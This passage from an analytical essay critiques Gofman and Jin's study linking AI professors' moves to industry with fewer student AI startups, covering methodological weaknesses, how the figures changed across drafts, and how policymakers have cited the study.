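If the departures caused the decline, the number of AI founders from affected universities should have followed the same trend as elsewhere before the professors left. If it was already falling, something else was probably responsible. The 2022 manuscript does not check this. Gofman and Jin could have tested whether classes produced fewer founders when professors left one to three years *after* those classes graduated, since such departures cannot change what the graduates learned at university. Their data would allow this test for the classes of 2010 to 2015. A clear negative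 estimate would suggest that demand or something else caused the decline.

The missing Poisson regression would also help assess the rival explanations. It would put the estimates for AI founders, other IT founders, local founders and founders who moved away on the same percentage scale, so comparing them would no longer require rough conversions.

Another problem is that professors left different universities in different years, so regressions with university and year fixed effects may compare universities losing professors now with universities that have already lost them. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of new industries in Puerto Rico, explains that this can bias an estimate or even reverse its sign when effects vary over time or between groups.

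Suppose a university lost a professor in 2006. That departure falls in the early window of the classes of 2010 to 2012, but the class of 2013 counts as unaffected. If the university never replaced the professor, the class of 2013 is harmed too, and comparing it with the earlier classes makes the harm look smaller than it was. In other cases the bias could go the other way. Newer methods avoid such comparisons, but they often give less precise estimates, as *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) points out. The loss of precision matters in a study with so few departures. Many of these methods also assume a single, permanent change, but a university's departure rate can rise and fall several times.

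### When professors had no choice

The best solution would be to find professors who left for reasons unrelated to their universities' prospects. Waldinger (2010) studied such a case in *Quality Matters*. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none.

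Waldinger followed 690 students who completed doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, and compared changes at departments that lost professors to dismissals with those at departments that did not. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. Waldinger identified equal trends before the dismissals as the crucial assumption, and reported several checks that supported it.

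The expulsions avoid the problem of shared demand, because no company was bidding for the professors and their students. Most of the professors emigrated soon after losing their posts, so they could hardly keep supervising students. Universities also took years to replace them. By contrast, an American university that lost an AI professor to Google could start looking for a successor immediately.

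Waldinger's results make it more plausible that losing AI professors harms doctoral students, but they concern academic careers and much larger losses than a typical AI department suffered. They also do not show how the harm occurs, since a well-known professor can help a student's career through recommendations as well as teaching. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found that the quality of professors' department colleagues did not affect the professors' productivity. He suggested that the department matters more to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, losing contacts may harm students, as well as losing knowledge.

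## Citing the study as evidence of harm from losing AI professors

Newspapers and policy reports have mostly cited drafts of the study, which differ from the final version in their data, headline figure and some of their findings. The version to cite is Gofman and Jin's article in the Journal of Finance, volume 79, issue 1, pages 631–667.

### How the numbers changed

Metz (2019) reported on the first draft, then titled "Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital, and Innovation", in the New York Times on 6 September 2019, the day the draft came out. Gofman and Jin had found 153 professors who left their universities for industry and 68 who moved while keeping part-time roles. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) includes more figures from this stage, in a section credited to Gofman and Jin. Gofman's 2021 post mixes old and new figures.

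| | 2019 draft | 2021 post | 2022 manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 221 | 211 | 211 |
| Professors who founded startups | – | close to 90 | 62 |
| Universities | – | 69 | 84 |
| AI founders among graduates | 363 | 363 | 504 |
| Their AI startups | 177 | 177 | 432 |
| Fall in founders | 13% | – | nearly 5% |

The 13% and the "nearly 5%" both describe the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation, so anyone who quotes 13% is using a figure that Gofman and Jin have replaced. The effect may have shrunk less than it appears, though. The newer figure, 4.6% before rounding, is a fall in one plus the number of founders, equivalent to about 11% fewer founders at the sample average. Neither Metz nor *Measurement in AI Policy* explains how Gofman and Jin calculated the 13%. If it was a fall in the number of founders itself, the two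 estimates nearly agree.

The early sample had about two founders per startup and the later one had 1.2, so Gofman and Jin probably changed how they matched founders to companies as well as adding universities. They also seem to have changed how they looked for professors. According to the AI Index, they supplemented LinkedIn with Scopus, a database of academic publications, but in the 2022 manuscript they describe using only LinkedIn profiles to identify departures.

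The 2022 manuscript leaves out two findings that would matter a great deal to universities. In his post, Gofman wrote that professors who kept a university position while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely. He suggested that this was because they have less attention for students, occupy a position the university could otherwise fill, and tend to be the most prominent professors. The last reason undermines the comparison. If prominent professors are the ones who keep their positions, the greater harm may come from losing a prominent professor's time rather than from the part-time arrangement.

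The other finding Gofman reported is that weaker replacements increased the harm, and that he and Jin saw no measurable effect when the replacement had similar credentials. A university that can attract an equally good replacement is probably thriving in other ways too, so this may not show that a university can undo the harm by hiring well. The group with similar replacements must also have been small, since only 141 professors left completely, and the lack of a measurable effect may just mean there was too little data. Anyone who uses either finding should cite the post and mention that the later manuscript leaves the finding out.

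### Who called the effect causal?

The causal wording comes from Gofman and Jin themselves. In their section of *Measurement in AI Policy*, they reported a "negative causal effect" on the quantity and quality of innovation. In their 2022 manuscript, they wrote that departures are "associated with" fewer founders and less funding, but also that a rise in departures "leads to" about 5% fewer founders.

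The AI Index said that departures "have a negative effect" on student startups. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a 2020 draft of the study as evidence of a "direct negative impact" on student entrepreneurship before switching to the more careful "linked". "Direct" is the hardest of these words to defend, because the clearest estimates are for professors who left before many of the students had enrolled.

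All of these publications rely on the same study, so a reader who meets the claim in three of them should count it once. The people involved also overlap, though there is nothing improper in this. In their acknowledgements, Gofman and Jin thank the Times reporter Cade Metz, participants in a 2019 AI Index workshop, and the MIT professor Scott Stern, whom Metz quoted on the need to invest in "the seed corn".

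### Are the students worse off?

Metz opened his article by writing that the departures had "hurt the post-college prospects of students". The study cannot support this, because it covers only graduates who founded companies. A graduate who takes a well-paid job at Google instead of starting a company reduces the number of founders but does not have poor prospects.

Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, made this objection in the same article. He told Metz that students who don't start their own firms may still work in AI and "may be doing this in other ways". His objection holds even if every estimate in the study is correct, and Gofman and Jin cannot answer it without data on graduates' jobs.

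Some of those graduates may also found companies later. Gofman and Jin cite research by Tania Babina and Sabrina Howell, who found that corporate research and development leads employees to start more companies. The startup data end in 2020, so the study would count someone who graduated in 2016 and spent five years at a large company before founding a startup as never having founded one.

Departures may also attract a different kind of student. Gofman and Jin consider whether applicants who want jobs in AI prefer a university whose professors have gone to industry, because they hope to use the connections. Contrary to what Gofman and Jin conclude, this could explain a fall in startups, because students who choose a university for its links to employers are probably less likely to found companies, however much they learn there.

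The study is also weak evidence about teaching. Metz noted that Gofman and Jin did not directly analyse how well students were trained after professors left. They had no exam results or course evaluations.

### What policymakers have used it for

According to the note under Gofman's post, his research "featured prominently" in reports by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and two think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security. The note doesn't include the reports' titles, so it's worth finding the reports and checking what they cite the study for before repeating this claim.

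The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), part of its final report, that academic research was weakening because of a "brain drain of professors" and because graduate students were going to industry. It used this to argue that federal spending on non-defence AI research should double each year to reach $32 billion by the 2026 fiscal year.

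Gofman and Jin's study would be poor support for that argument. Gofman and Jin measured startups, and their only figures on research are the citations of the professors who left. Those figures show that universities lost influential people, but not that the remaining staff produced less or worse research. The study also has no data on other countries, so it cannot show that the United States lost ground to them.

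The commission's remedies might not help students much either. NSCAI proposed awards of about $5.5 million over five years for up to 100 leading AI researchers, who would have to spend 75% of their time on research. That could keep a professor at a university while leaving little time for teaching. CSET warns that professors with large grants can go years without teaching undergraduates or master's students, although they usually still supervise doctoral students. Master's graduates are the largest group of AI founders in Gofman and Jin's study.

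CSET accepts that departures can harm student startups but doubts that they explain why universities are short of AI teachers. It relies mainly on the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association collects data from more than 140 American computer science departments each year. Since 2003, between 11% and 18% of the professors who left their posts each year went to industry, with no clear upward trend. In a separate survey of 105 departments in 2020, about 32% had lost staff to industry, but about 38% had hired staff from industry.

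These figures are compatible with the steep rise that Gofman and Jin found. The Taulbee figures cover all of computer science, so a surge among AI professors could easily be too small to show. They are also shares of all departures, so the number of professors going to industry could rise while the share stayed flat.

The stronger part of CSET's case is the growth in student numbers. Between 2011 and 2020, enrolment in the surveyed departments tripled from 60,661 to 182,262, while the number of faculty rose by only 43%, from 4,363 to 6,230. To keep the 2011 ratio of students to faculty, these departments would have needed about 6,900 more faculty in 2020, far more than the 211 departures Gofman and Jin found in 15 years. Departments also continued to fill 70% to 80% of their open tenure-track posts within a year, which suggests that they had too few posts rather than too few candidates.

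A government that wants more people to learn AI should probably fund new teaching posts before trying to keep existing professors. Gofman and Jin's study is more relevant to the narrower problem of losing a few leading researchers whose knowledge a new lecturer cannot easily replace.

### What the professors did in industry

Gofman and Jin state that they do not study the short-term economic benefits of the departures or their long-term effect on welfare. Gofman was less cautious in his post, suggesting that society "may be sacrificing long-term gains in growth for short-term benefits".

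Gofman and Jin do not calculate the total number of founders lost, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average departure rate over the six years before graduation is 0.010. Multiplied by the estimate of −2.289 for all departures, this implies about 0.04 fewer AI founders per graduating class, or about 30 across the 756 classes in the sample. The range within two standard errors is roughly 4 to 55. The real number could be higher, because many professors left universities that produce many founders, such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

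Over a similar period, 62 of the departing professors founded AI startups themselves, so it is quite possible that the departures did not reduce the total number of AI startups. Other companies bought a fifth of the professors' startups, on average three and a half years after they were founded. Counting startups also leaves out whatever the other 149 professors achieved at existing companies.

Akcigit and colleagues have much better evidence on what researchers do after they move. Researchers who permanently leave academia publish 65% fewer papers a year, and their chance of publishing any falls by 30 percentage points. They produce 530% more patents a year, but their chance of producing any rises by only six percentage points, so the 530% increase is most likely from a very low base. Their earnings rise by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who change jobs within academia. Akcigit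 and colleagues see this as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation.

This is the study to cite for claims about research output. It does not settle whether society gains or loses, since a single patented product may be worth more than many papers, or much less. It also focuses on the people who moved and provides little evidence about the departments they left.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) raises another concern, that strong demand from industry could leave too few AI researchers to work in the public interest. It tracks moves from academia to industry through publication records. Because people publish much less after moving, this method probably misses many moves, which is a good reason to prefer the employment records that Akcigit and colleagues used.

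Companies also point out that they give back to universities. A Google spokesman told Metz that the company had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005, and that many professors had returned to their universities after working at Google. The money comes to less than $20 million a year and does not replace a missing teacher. The returning professors are a better argument, because they may bring back knowledge that students could not otherwise get. Gofman and Jin do not separate professors who returned from those who did not.

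### Does the finding apply in 2026?

Industry now has far more to offer AI researchers than it did between 2004 and 2014, the years used for the study's clearest estimates. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. That researcher had co-founded a startup, so the case shows that founding an AI company can lead to an enormous job offer, but it is not an example of a professor leaving. Technology firms have also spent billions on hiring the leading staff of startups without buying the companies. The prospect of being hired in these ways gives graduates a reason to found AI companies, and it barely existed when Gofman and Jin's founders were starting out.

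If departures have risen as sharply in 2026 as press reports suggest, multiplying the study's estimates by the new number of departures would be a mistake. In the earlier period, a department typically lost one professor at a time and could ask colleagues to cover the teaching. A department that loses three of its seven AI professors in a year may have to cancel courses or stop admitting doctoral students, and the harm could be much more than three times that of losing one.

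Founders may depend less on AI professors than they used to. When the professors in the main estimates left, few people outside university laboratories understood deep learning. Today a founder can pay for access to a capable model and build a product on it without knowing how to train one. Crunchbase might tag that company "artificial intelligence", just as it would a company that develops its own models. Professors probably matter less to the first company than to the second, so the average effect of losing a professor may well have fallen across tagged companies, even if founders who develop the technology itself need as much expertise as ever.

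Some early evidence suggests that AI tools make it easier to start companies in general. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Marchesi and Tang compared American industries by how much AI could help with their tasks. From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the number of new firms rose more in the industries where AI could help most. The paper is a work in progress, and its data end less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. It also concerns companies that might use AI, whereas Gofman and Jin studied companies that sell it. Marchesi and Tang's result is compatible with theirs, but it is a reason not to cite the fall in AI startups as evidence about entrepreneurship as a whole.

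Researchers can now directly test the effect of the 80 departures in 2017 and 2018, which hardly entered the original regressions. Those departures came four to six years before the classes of 2021 to 2024 graduated. Most of those graduates have had time to start companies, given the average of 2.4 years between graduation and founding that Gofman and Jin found. The effect of the 2026 departures will take much longer to assess. On the same timing, they would mainly affect the classes of 2030 to 2032, whose AI founders would typically start their companies between 2032 and 2034.
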